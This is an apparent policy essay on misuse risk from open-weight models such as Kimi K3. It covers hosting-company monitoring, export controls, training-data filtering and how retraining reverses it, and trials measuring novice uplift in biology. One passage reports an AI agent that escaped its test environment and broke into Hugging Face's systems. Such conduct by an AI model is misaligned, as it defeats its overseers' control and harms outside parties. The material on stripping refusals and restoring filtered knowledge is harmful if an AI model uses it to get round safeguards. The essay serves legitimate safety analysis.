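K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, or about four and a half bits per parameter, so Moonshot has already compressed them heavily. Compressing them much further would probably make the model worse. The table compares K3 with three smaller models. The figure for Beam assumes four bits per parameter. The last column counts only the memory that holds the weights, and running a model takes more than that.

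| Model | Parameters | Memory for the weights | Data-centre processors (80 GB each) |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 21 billion | Up to 16 GB | One, though many laptops will do |
| gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | Up to 80 GB | One |
| Beam | 501 billion | About 250 GB | Four |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,560 GB | Twenty |

A gaming card with 32 GB of memory could hold about a fiftieth of K3. A person could still run it at home by using slower methods for models that don't fit in memory, or by buying enough processors, so its size makes home use slow or expensive rather than impossible. Hadley calls size a logistics barrier rather than a safety property, and notes that the barrier disappears as soon as someone with the right hardware offers the model as a service.

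K3 is much easier to store than to run, since its weights fit on an ordinary external disk. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that nobody can reliably prove that all copies of a model's weights are gone. Even if every hosting company dropped K3, people could keep their copies until the hardware to run it became cheap enough.

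Newer models may also need less hardware for the same work. Reflection AI says Beam is competitive with larger models such as GLM-5.2 and uses a third to a quarter of the computing power that many models of its class need to produce an answer. Beam is still too big for a gaming graphics card, but it would fit in a single server. A small company or a university department might own such a server, and then no hosting company would see the requests.

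### What hosting and cloud companies can see

In July 2026 the five most-used models on OpenRouter were all Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The people using them could have downloaded the weights, but they paid someone else to run the models. This suggests that convenience is a strong reason to use a hosting company even when the weights are free. The ranking leaves out everyone who runs a model privately, so it can't show what share of all use goes through a company.

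A hosting company receives the full text of each request and could run the same checks as OpenAI. When a request comes through a marketplace, however, the marketplace holds the account and payment details, and the hosting company may not know who sent the text. Either company could miss a pattern that would be obvious to someone with both the text and the account details, unless they have agreed how to pass on a warning.

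Agarwal tested K3 on Moonshot's own service, which had a filter in front of the model, and on another company's machines, which ran the official weights without such a filter. The model's step-by-step reasoning was also on in the first test and off in the second, so differences between the answers are not evidence of how well the filter works. But the set-up shows how easily a safeguard can be lost when a model moves from its developer to another company, even though nobody has altered the model.

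A hosting company without a filter may still keep logs for billing or for fixing faults, even if it never checks them for danger, and police who already have a suspect could ask for them. Some hosting companies promise their customers not to keep any text, which many businesses want for good reasons, and police would then have little to request.

Cloud companies see only the customer and the hardware he rents. An order for twenty data-centre processors would stand out if it came from a private person, but not from a start-up. The cloud company also can't tell from the bill whether the customer is running K3 or something else, let alone what he is asking it.

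Companies have few legal duties to check how their customers use AI models. The United States and Canada seem to have no general requirement that hosting companies scan requests for attack planning, or that cloud companies find out which models their customers run. The European Union's duty to report suspected threats to life might apply to a hosting company, but it covers only what the company knows, which will be very little if it never checks. Canada's Bill C-34 would not require companies to search either.

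A company hosting K3 could see an attacker using it, but often nobody is responsible for looking. A law could make the company responsible, which isn't possible for a model on a laptop because no company hosts it.

### When a capability reaches a private machine

The shorter of the two time lags that matter here is how far the best open-weight models, whatever hardware they need, trail the best closed ones. UK AISI puts it at four to seven months for hacking, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025. K3 came out after those tests. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, an essay on the release, puts the gap in general performance at perhaps three to five months, down from a disputed six to nine. This informed guess does not separate the lead of closed models over open ones from the lead of American companies over Chinese ones. Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned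 K3 to do well on popular benchmarks, in which case the real gap would be wider.

The longer lag is between the frontier and models that fit on consumer hardware. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated it at 6 to 12 months. That estimate is now 16 months old, a long time in this field.

One can estimate when an ability will reach a private machine by adding the longer lag to the release date of the first closed model that had it. The next table does this for three closed models. It assumes that both lags stay the same and apply to the ability in question, and either assumption could be wrong.

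| Closed model and release date | Some open-weight model matches it (4–7 months) | A model on one gaming card matches it (6–12 months) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | March to June 2026 | May to November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | June to September 2026 | August 2026 to February 2027 |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | August to November 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |

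The middle column has held up fairly well so far. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, from June 2026, was about as good as Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks and Opus 4.5 on long ones. In biology, the best open-weight models in November were close to GPT-5.5 on knowledge tests, seven months after its release. But UK AISI warns that its figures don't predict whether open models will repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview made in April. K3, released three months after that jump, still fell well short of the best closed models.

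The last column has no comparable check. If the estimate still holds, models that run on home machines have by now caught up with Opus 4.5 in general ability and may have caught up with GPT-5.5.

The same method gives a rough date for when home machines will match K3. If K3 is three to five months behind the frontier and home machines are six to twelve months behind, they should match it one to nine months after its release, between August 2026 and April 2027.

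The early end of that range is hard to believe. A model that fits on a gaming card has perhaps a fiftieth of K3's parameters, so it can store far fewer of the obscure facts that matter in a laboratory. But even if the delay were 18 months, K3's size would only postpone the problem. Any new duty on hosting companies would help most during that period, and a law that took three years to pass would mainly help with whatever models were then too big for a home computer.

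### The dispute over controls

Hadley fears unrestricted models more than most people in this debate do, but he regards open models as among the most valuable developments in the field. He wants developers to try to remove their model's refusals before they publish it, and to report the results. If they succeed and the model is very capable, he thinks a restricted release, or none, would be proportionate.

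K3 is a good case for his other proposal, duties along the supply chain, because most people who download it still need a company to run it for them. But checks on customers who run unrestricted versions *at scale* would mainly catch someone setting up a rogue chatbot service. A lone attacker might need only a few hundred requests, so the hosting company would have to examine the requests themselves to notice the attack, which would intrude more on everyone else.

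Governments already have export controls, and the United States has used them on closed models. On 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including those living in the United States, could use Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) uses the episode to introduce the question of what such controls could do about open weights. It argues that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

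The June order took effect quickly because Anthropic had the models on servers it controlled. A similar order about K3 would have had to come before 27 July and from a government that Moonshot obeys, which in practice means China's. After that date, the remaining points of control are the hardware and the companies that operate it. *The Closing Window* also argues that restraining the training of a dangerous model is much easier than restraining its use, and that once the model exists, governments would have to monitor or control the computers that run it. That would be a large but imaginable task for K3, but for gpt-oss-20b it would mean watching people's laptops, which hardly anyone would accept.

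Other people worry that restricting access to models makes the world less safe. *Moonshot's Red Queen* argues that when open models were at least six months behind closed ones, it made sense to limit access to a new closed model for two months so that defenders could fix software first. The gap may now be closer to five months, counted from when a leading company finishes the main phase of training. If the company then spends two months on further training and tests, and another two on restricted access, most defenders would have the model for only one month before an open one matched it. On this view, the greater danger may be that well-meaning people don't get the model's abilities in time.

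This is a good argument about hacking, because a software company can fix a flaw within days of learning about it. UK AISI also treats the gap as preparation time, though it has in mind defenders who already have access to the best closed models. The argument is much weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can respond to a new model by developing and distributing a vaccine within five months. It is weaker still for shootings, because early access to a chatbot does nothing to protect a school.

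Open models have already helped defenders in at least one serious incident. During a test of hacking ability, an AI agent driven by OpenAI's models escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* recounts that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to decode the material the agent left behind and work out what it had done. Investigators have good reason to use an open model for this work, since it lets them keep stolen passwords and attack code on their own machines.

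This privacy also worries Hadley, because an attacker who runs a model on his own server keeps his plans from AI companies in the same way that a hospital keeps its patients' records from them. UK AISI lists other benefits of open models. Users can adapt them to a particular job and pay only for computing, and researchers can study their inner workings, as some of the institute's own safety staff do.

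Open models also make people less dependent on the developer and its government. When Anthropic switched off its two models in June, its customers could do nothing. Somebody with a copy of K3 and the machines to run it would have kept working. That is a strong reason for companies and governments outside the United States to prefer open weights, and it will remain one even though a few people might misuse them.

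Duties on hosting companies would preserve most of these benefits. Hospitals, researchers and governments could still download K3 and run it on their own hardware. People who rent access would lose some privacy, but those who use ChatGPT or Claude have already accepted similar checks. The main weakness is that a hosting company in a country without such duties could serve customers in countries that have them. Still, an attacker would have to find an obscure foreign service, pay it and trust it with his plans, which is more trouble than most known attackers have taken so far.

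### The Belfer Center's predictions

The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (October 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to such an event. Casper helped write it, as did Juelich, who interviewed the former Boko Haram members. It ends with nine predictions that later events could prove wrong.

Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that the group counts a terrorist incident as major if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does over $1 billion of damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting, with eight people murdered and about 25 injured, would have been too small to qualify even if it had counted as terrorism. Casper expects a major incident to come from biology, chemistry or hacking, fields that companies and governments already watch.

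That expectation doesn't fit the known cases very well. They mostly involve guns, knives and bombs, and a bombing can easily injure more than 50 people. An AI-assisted bombing on that scale seems at least as likely to come first, though it would fall outside the paper's predictions, which concern cyber, biological and chemical attacks.

The second idea bears directly on K3. Casper told Pazzanese that a very large attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. This sounds right, but it covers most existing models. Only an attack that used a closed model with good safeguards would count against it, and after a disaster few people would call the safeguards good. GAO's investigators got attack plans from all four of the leading chatbots they tried, so one could argue that no closed model has good safeguards even now. The prediction would be easier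 to test if it had come with a list of the models whose safeguards were considered adequate before any attack.

Casper's prediction also covers two very different situations. If an attacker had used K3 through a hosting company, the company could have read his requests, and investigators could later ask why it had not. If he had used a small model on his own laptop, nobody could have read them. Both attacks would involve an open-weight model, so the prediction would be correct in either case.

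## The Deep Ignorance experiments and removing knowledge before release

Nobody else can read what an attacker asks a model on his own laptop, but the model's developer can still influence what it is able to answer. Refusal training does this only superficially, because the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights and people can remove the refusals. Developers can also try data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training text before training starts, so that the model never learns it and can't provide it even without refusals.

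Filtering training data does not require a provider to monitor how people use the model. *Deep Ignorance*, a summary by EleutherAI, the nonprofit research group that led the best-known experiment, argues that suppressing knowledge after training is plausibly effective only when people use a model through a service its developer monitors.

### Training a model without the material

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. The models had the same design and were trained on the same amount of text, but for some of them the researchers first removed documents on dual-use biology from the training data.

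Their filter had two stages. Software searched every document for specialist terms and approved any with fewer than two, which was more than 90% of them. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, then judged whether the remaining documents were really about the unwanted subjects. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped this second stage and dropped everything the word search had caught, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training, so the computing it requires is not a good reason to skip it.

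The researchers tested the models on public multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with about 25% for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, but did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

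The unfiltered model was not very good at biology either. The team stopped training it once it could answer half of the original questions, and none of the models was competitive with the best models of its size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can prevent a model from learning a modest amount of factual knowledge, but not that it can keep a leading model from gaining expert knowledge.

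### Putting the knowledge back

Anyone with the weights can try to teach the model the knowledge that was filtered out of its training data. Researchers call a safeguard tamper-resistant if undoing it takes a lot of retraining. Earlier safeguards, which tried to suppress knowledge a model already had, typically failed within a few hundred steps of retraining (a step is one small adjustment to the weights). O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on the kind of text they had removed, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words). They report that these models withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with the earlier safeguards.

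The filtered models also still lacked the filtered-out information after retraining on ordinary encyclopedia articles, while the same retraining quickly undid the best of the earlier methods. This matters because many people adapt open-weight models for innocent reasons, and some would otherwise remove a safeguard by accident.

In a press release from the University of Oxford, which took part in the study, Casper said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities", even after further training. The paper is more cautious, describing 10,000 steps as not very much in absolute terms because anyone able to run 100 could almost certainly run thousands. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the safeguard would take less than $100 of computing.

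That estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to retrain a model. O'Brien and colleagues think the text may be the main obstacle. Their harmless stand-in for such text had about 24,000 documents, and its makers had spent more than $200,000 on it and the related tests. Collecting dangerous material would take expertise that a novice lacks, and someone with that expertise would need the model less. But a capable group could do the work once and share the result, so a novice would need neither the text nor the skill.

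O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching their models false biology, hoping to make accurate biology harder to learn. This didn't work, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the dangerous-knowledge tests. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Information supplied in a conversation

A model trained on filtered data can still use information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding one of the older safeguards to the filtering prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

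The researchers reply that a model with a search tool probably offers limited uplift, because the person could have used the same tool without the model. This is only partly convincing, because a novice may find the right paper and not understand it, and a model that explains it line by line could save him weeks. GAO's investigators were worried about this kind of help, since none of the information they got from chatbots was new.

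The limitation is less useful to someone who insists on staying offline, because he has to work out which documents he needs and get them. An unfiltered model would have much of their content in its weights.

### Filters in the models people download

Several large developers say they filter training data, but they rarely publish enough detail for anyone to judge the results. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused the filters it had built for GPT-4o and also halved several biology datasets, as Wallace and colleagues describe.

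Casper and colleagues count gpt-oss as a case in which filtering did not work. That may be too harsh. Removing half the text on a subject is very different from removing all of it, because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. But gpt-oss had also been filtered, and the retrained version still beat most human experts on practical laboratory knowledge. Perhaps the filter was too narrow, or filtering works less well on a model 17 times the size of those in *Deep Ignorance*. Outsiders can't tell which without knowing how much text OpenAI removed.

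Anthropic's published experiment had a smaller effect than *Deep Ignorance*. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data, and the model's score on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. They did not test whether retraining would restore the lost knowledge.

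Deep Ignorance also found that it is hard to tell in advance which filter will work. The classifier that was most accurate on sample documents took too much compute to run on every document, so the researchers used it only to recheck documents that a lighter classifier had flagged. Yet a model trained on data filtered this way scored slightly higher on the harmful questions than a model trained on unfiltered data.

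Filtering is also common in specialised biological models, which learn from genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing the weights, according to UK AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026). In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) used an evaluation framework called BioRiskEval and found that filtered knowledge may persist in one such model. Scale AI, which took part in the research, considers the model's predictions too unreliable to be easily weaponised.

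### Whether filtering works on larger models

A larger model might still learn what its developer tried to filter out. It learns more from each example, so it could learn more from a few documents that the filter misses, and it may be better at working out a missing fact from related ones. Casper and colleagues list both possibilities as open questions.

Studies from 2026 are somewhat encouraging, although all used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance*. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They hid individual words and phrases from the models during training. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. When they removed whole documents instead,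 the figure was about one-thirtieth.

In both versions, filtering had a greater effect on larger models. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same pattern in models of up to 5 billion parameters after removing virology and other subjects. Maiwald and colleagues found it in protein models of up to 3 billion parameters trained without viral proteins. The filtered models improved at the missing subject as they grew, but the unfiltered ones improved faster.

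Within this range, larger models did not make up for what the filter removed. But Kimi K3 has 560 times as many parameters as the largest of these models, and it can reason through a problem in many steps, which models this small do poorly if at all. These studies mostly measured how well a model predicts text or recalls facts, so they are weaker evidence about a model that could derive a missing fact. A developer could test this by training two models of perhaps 100 billion parameters, identical except that only one used the filter, and having experts question both.

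The cost of undoing a filter also seems to rise with model size, but it starts very low. Maiwald and colleagues put it at $47 to $79 for the largest protein models, and it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters between their two largest sizes. If that held for language models, which is a big assumption, the computing would cost about $2,000 to $3,000 for a model the size of gpt-oss-120b and $45,000 to $75,000 for one the size of K3. The cost for a K3-sized model would deter most individuals, but not the attacker with a million dollars whom OpenAI had in mind when it tested gpt-oss.

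A lone attacker who wants privacy has to use a small model, and filters are cheapest to undo on small models. Undoing them on a model like K3 might be expensive, but most people need a hosting company to run a model that large, so a provider could still monitor their use.

Developers may be able to make the removed knowledge harder to restore. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical documents and then, at regular intervals during training, used some of them to make the model worse at medicine. At about 1 billion parameters, this model needed 20 times as much retraining text to catch up with an unfiltered model as one that had only been filtered. At a ninth of that size, it needed three times as much. The larger model still caught up after about 2 million tokens, which is very little. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because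 Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues tested theirs with questions. But it is a reason not to treat any single figure as the strength of the safeguard.

### The cost to biology

Some of the research that helps people make vaccines also helps people make weapons, so a filter strict enough to be effective will probably remove some useful science. Chen and colleagues found that filtering too aggressively mainly hurt their model's performance in chemistry and biology. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, hiding medical words slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology and had no noticeable effect on its knowledge of more distant subjects.

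*Deep Ignorance* may understate this drawback. O'Brien and colleagues checked ordinary biology with school and college questions, but left virology and medical genetics out of their tests of harmless knowledge because those subjects overlapped so much with what they were trying to remove. That was a sensible way to test the filter, but the finding of no damage to unrelated abilities is therefore little evidence of how useful the model would be to a virologist.

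Filtered models can also be misleading. Some of Rathi and Radford's models gave fluent but completely false answers to medical questions. Such answers might waste an attacker's time, but they could hurt someone who asks about a symptom. The model trained with hidden words learned to refuse medical questions more easily than an unfiltered one, so a developer could have it decline instead of making something up.

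Roland and colleagues trained models with a separate, removable part for each sensitive subject, so that the knowledge could be kept for those who need it. With a part removed, the model performed much like one that had never seen that subject, and it resisted a small amount of retraining about as well. A developer could publish the weights without the virology part and offer the complete model to verified researchers through its own service. The developer could then see those researchers' requests, while everyone else could still run the published version privately. The developer would have to keep the virology part from leaking.

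### What filtering could restore

Filtering could take over one of the jobs of refusals, withholding specialist knowledge, and would still work when the model runs on a laptop with no company involved. It would be most useful in biology and chemistry, where an attacker may need facts that are rare and hard to piece together. It would do almost nothing to prevent shootings or stabbings, which require no such knowledge.

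Filtering also doesn't seem to change how willing a model is to help. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts, which come from a small share of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. A filtered model could still agree with someone's grievances or encourage him to carry out an attack, the kind of influence that worries Hadley.

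Filtering also can't change models that people have already downloaded. While those remain available, filtering a new model withholds only what the older ones can't provide. That could still matter if future models would otherwise be much better at solving problems in a laboratory. But because an attacker needs only one good unfiltered model, most developers of capable open-weight models would have to filter their data, either by choice or because governments require it.

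Even a filter that nobody could undo would not replace provider reports, because when a filtered model on a laptop fails to answer, only the attacker knows that he asked and that he has to look elsewhere.

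## Trials of what novices can do with AI help

Developers who filter dangerous biological information out of a model assume that someone could otherwise have acted on it. A novice who gets a correct answer still has to carry out the steps. Several research teams have tested how well novices do this by giving some people AI and others only the internet.

The difference in performance between the group with AI and the group without it is the most direct measure of uplift available. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word "uplift" because it presumes that AI makes people better at the task, which the evidence does not always show. In the largest trial at a laboratory bench, the group without AI did slightly better on the main measure.

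### Eight weeks at the bench

For that trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston with no more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so they probably had an advantage over the average person. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, with the misuse classifiers switched off.

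The participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, five days a week, from late June to late August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used low-risk materials. Everyone had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training. They received no instructions for the tasks and had to work out which of the supplied materials they needed. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

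The main measure was success at all three core tasks, which four of the 77 people with AI achieved (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The next table uses the figures in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial.

| Task | Succeeded with AI and the internet | Succeeded with the internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
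| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. The difference between the groups narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among those who attended nearly every session. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues broke the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

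After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers pooled the results of all the tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. The pooled results suggest that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result, but a modest benefit fits the overall pattern better than no benefit.

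### What the null result leaves open

The trial found no significant difference on its main measure, but it could not rule out a large increase in success with AI. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times that of the internet-only group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 66 of every 1,000 novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval is compatible with about 16 to 172 succeeding with AI. An increase from 66 to 172 would matter a great deal to anyone trying to prevent a biological attack.

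Two more successes would have put the AI group ahead. The trial was large enough to detect the difference Hong and colleagues had planned for, between success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the low rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial is therefore fairly good evidence against a very large effect in mid-2025, but poor evidence against a moderate one.

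Biologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to succeed in the trial. Both predictions were much too high, and the expected gap did not appear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved closer together after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. They also thought that if a future repeat found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely.

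The few successes were also concentrated in the same people. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing the virus, about two people in each group would have managed both by chance. At least four people in the group with AI and at least five in the group without it did so. Aptitude or persistence may have mattered more than which tools people had. Averages can therefore obscure the results of unusually capable novices, which matter most here because an attack needs only one such person.

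It is hard to tell from the trial how a real attacker would do. The participants had 156 hours, about a month of full-time work, and were not allowed to study the tasks outside the sessions, while a determined person could keep going for a year. But the participants did not have to find materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one project, and they had no reason to hide what they were doing.

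### Large gains on written tasks

AI helped novices far more with tasks done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments on eight sets of biology problems. Some problems were multiple-choice, while others required programming and took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific background worked through many of the written questions over two months, alternating between AI and the internet alone. The other 47 could program, and each typically did one long task, either with AI or with the internet alone.

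AI raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The ratio of the two percentages is about 3.5. The gain is large by either measure, and the interval is well above 1, the value that would mean no effect.

On questions about practical problems in virology, novices with AI scored 28% and novices without it scored 5%. Experts who could search the internet but not use AI scored 22%. The novices with AI outscored the experts on three of the four problem sets that allowed a comparison. But the models often scored higher on their own than when novices used them.

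AI failed to improve scores on only one set of problems, and for that set the researchers had given everyone the scientific paper it was based on. The group without AI scored 58% and the group with AI scored 53%, which is not a significant difference. AI may therefore have helped the novices mostly by finding information for them. That explanation is uncertain, because the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions for this set, and some of the models refused to help. AI users also corrected more major errors, which suggests that AI did more than find information.

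The trial has other weaknesses. Participants knew whether they were using AI, which may have affected their effort and confidence, and the written results rest on only ten people. These problems are unlikely to explain all of such a large difference, but it would be unwise to treat 4.16 as a fixed value.

### Plans for an attack

Developers have also tested whether AI helps people write a plan. In 2025 Anthropic gave participants up to two days to describe how they would acquire a biological weapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude without its safeguards. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that biodefence experts gave much higher marks to the plans written with Claude, especially Claude Opus 4, and found substantially fewer critical failures in them.

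*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier trials in which experts' marks for written plans were 2.53 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4, and 1.70 times as high with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The 2.53 figure influenced the debate in 2025, when Anthropic put stronger protections on Opus 4 as a precaution. It doesn't mean that a person with Opus 4 was 2.53 times as likely to obtain a weapon, because a plan can earn many more marks and still contain a mistake that would make it fail.

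A much larger trial by Amazon found less benefit from AI help. Gupta and colleagues had 527 people, most with a little relevant coursework, write plans in the four fields with or without an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. To count as helping, the model had to raise scores by at least a tenth of the marking scale, and by more than chance would explain, both when people started from nothing and when they revised earlier work. It met that standard only for radiological plans, not for biology or the other two fields, and Amazon says it no longer met it after the company added protections.

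This doesn't necessarily contradict Anthropic's result, because the models were different and Amazon's standard was demanding. In Amazon's study, experts rated the model's teaching as at least expert-level in 69% of the chemistry plans they assessed, yet those plans did not improve enough to count as material uplift. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the experts had to guess whether they would work.

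### What text leaves out

A model can often supply the right answer to a written task, so a novice can get full marks by copying it without understanding it. In a laboratory, the novice still has to carry out the instructions, which means recognising the equipment, handling the material correctly and noticing when something has gone wrong. They may have to do this many times in a row, and a mistake on one day can ruin work that they don't check until a week later.

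Researchers call the missing part tacit knowledge or tacit skill. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, describes it as muscle memory and sense memory learned through hands-on mentorship. Anthropic gives the example of subtle visual cues that show when a reaction is ready, and also includes received wisdom that written procedures leave out. Someone who has never seen a healthy cell culture may not recognise one, even from a model's description.

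Participants in the Boston trial seem to have run into this problem. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because a video can show how an expert's hands move. Over time, the AI users also became less convinced that the models were helping them, while the people without AI became more convinced that AI would have helped.

In an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025), researchers first tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It often told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. An experienced technician would ignore that advice, but a beginner might spend some time looking for the button.

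The researchers switched to a text-based model for the pilot, in which ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Three of the five with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a lead at least that large about a quarter of the time. Specialists helped people who were stuck, so the pilot doesn't show what anyone could do alone.

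The evidence for tacit skill as a barrier is weaker than it looks, because people can evidently learn some practical skills from a screen even when that sounds impossible. More than half of the internet group in Boston learned to grow human cells without AI or a teacher, although the researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Anthropic saw no uplift in a 2024 trial of basic laboratory procedures with eight people, partly because everyone did surprisingly well.

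Bad advice was also part of the problem. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) reports what SecureBio and the research institute RAND found when they went back to the Boston participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked at the DNA task, in which AI had appeared to be of no use. The task began with choosing the right pieces and a suitable method, which needed no manual skill.

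In the AI group, 12 people finished the task, and only 29 had chosen a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the success rate in the practical part may have been as high as 41%. The original scoring suggests that about four in five failed at the practical part, because it counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials. Many of them had also asked for wrong materials and then used those. It is impossible to know how the others would have done with better advice, but the models failed at advising people on what to choose, which should have suited them.

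### Newer models

This matters because developers can correct bad advice by improving a model. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes the team found, and that they handle badly written questions better. The team expects that a new trial might find more uplift. They tested the advice, but not whether a novice given the better advice would finish the experiment.

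Models may also do some of a mentor's work, since a person can photograph a failed experiment, ask what went wrong and try again. In the Boston trial, 40% of the people with AI never uploaded an image, though those who uploaded more did not do noticeably better at growing cells. The UK AI Security Institute found models significantly more helpful than experts with PhDs at troubleshooting experiments, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*.

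The institute also found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a feasible procedure for recreating a virus, and that novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks. The first finding is another gain in writing. The second is more relevant, but it shows uplift only if we also know how novices did without a model, since some in the Boston trial succeeded without one.

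Models still have difficulty choosing what to do after a disappointing result. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, September 2026) gave AI agents the records from 20 real decisions in biology laboratories and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria, which were based on what the laboratories had decided. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next experiment. They often had the knowledge they needed but applied it only after a one-sentence hint, which an experienced biologist can give but a novice usually can't.

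Uplift may therefore be greater for people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that experts in neighbouring fields could use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. These people may already be skilled at laboratory work and able to recognise a failed experiment. There are far fewer of them than novices, but each could be closer to producing a working weapon. A trial with novices might miss this risk entirely.

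AI systems can also take on longer stretches of the work. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes agents that do some biological design work themselves, while people do the physical part. In *LabApprentice* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 wrote and ran programs for laboratory robots and instruments while researchers worked at the bench. Robots could eventually replace some of the manual skill that novices lack, but a person working at home is unlikely to have such robots.

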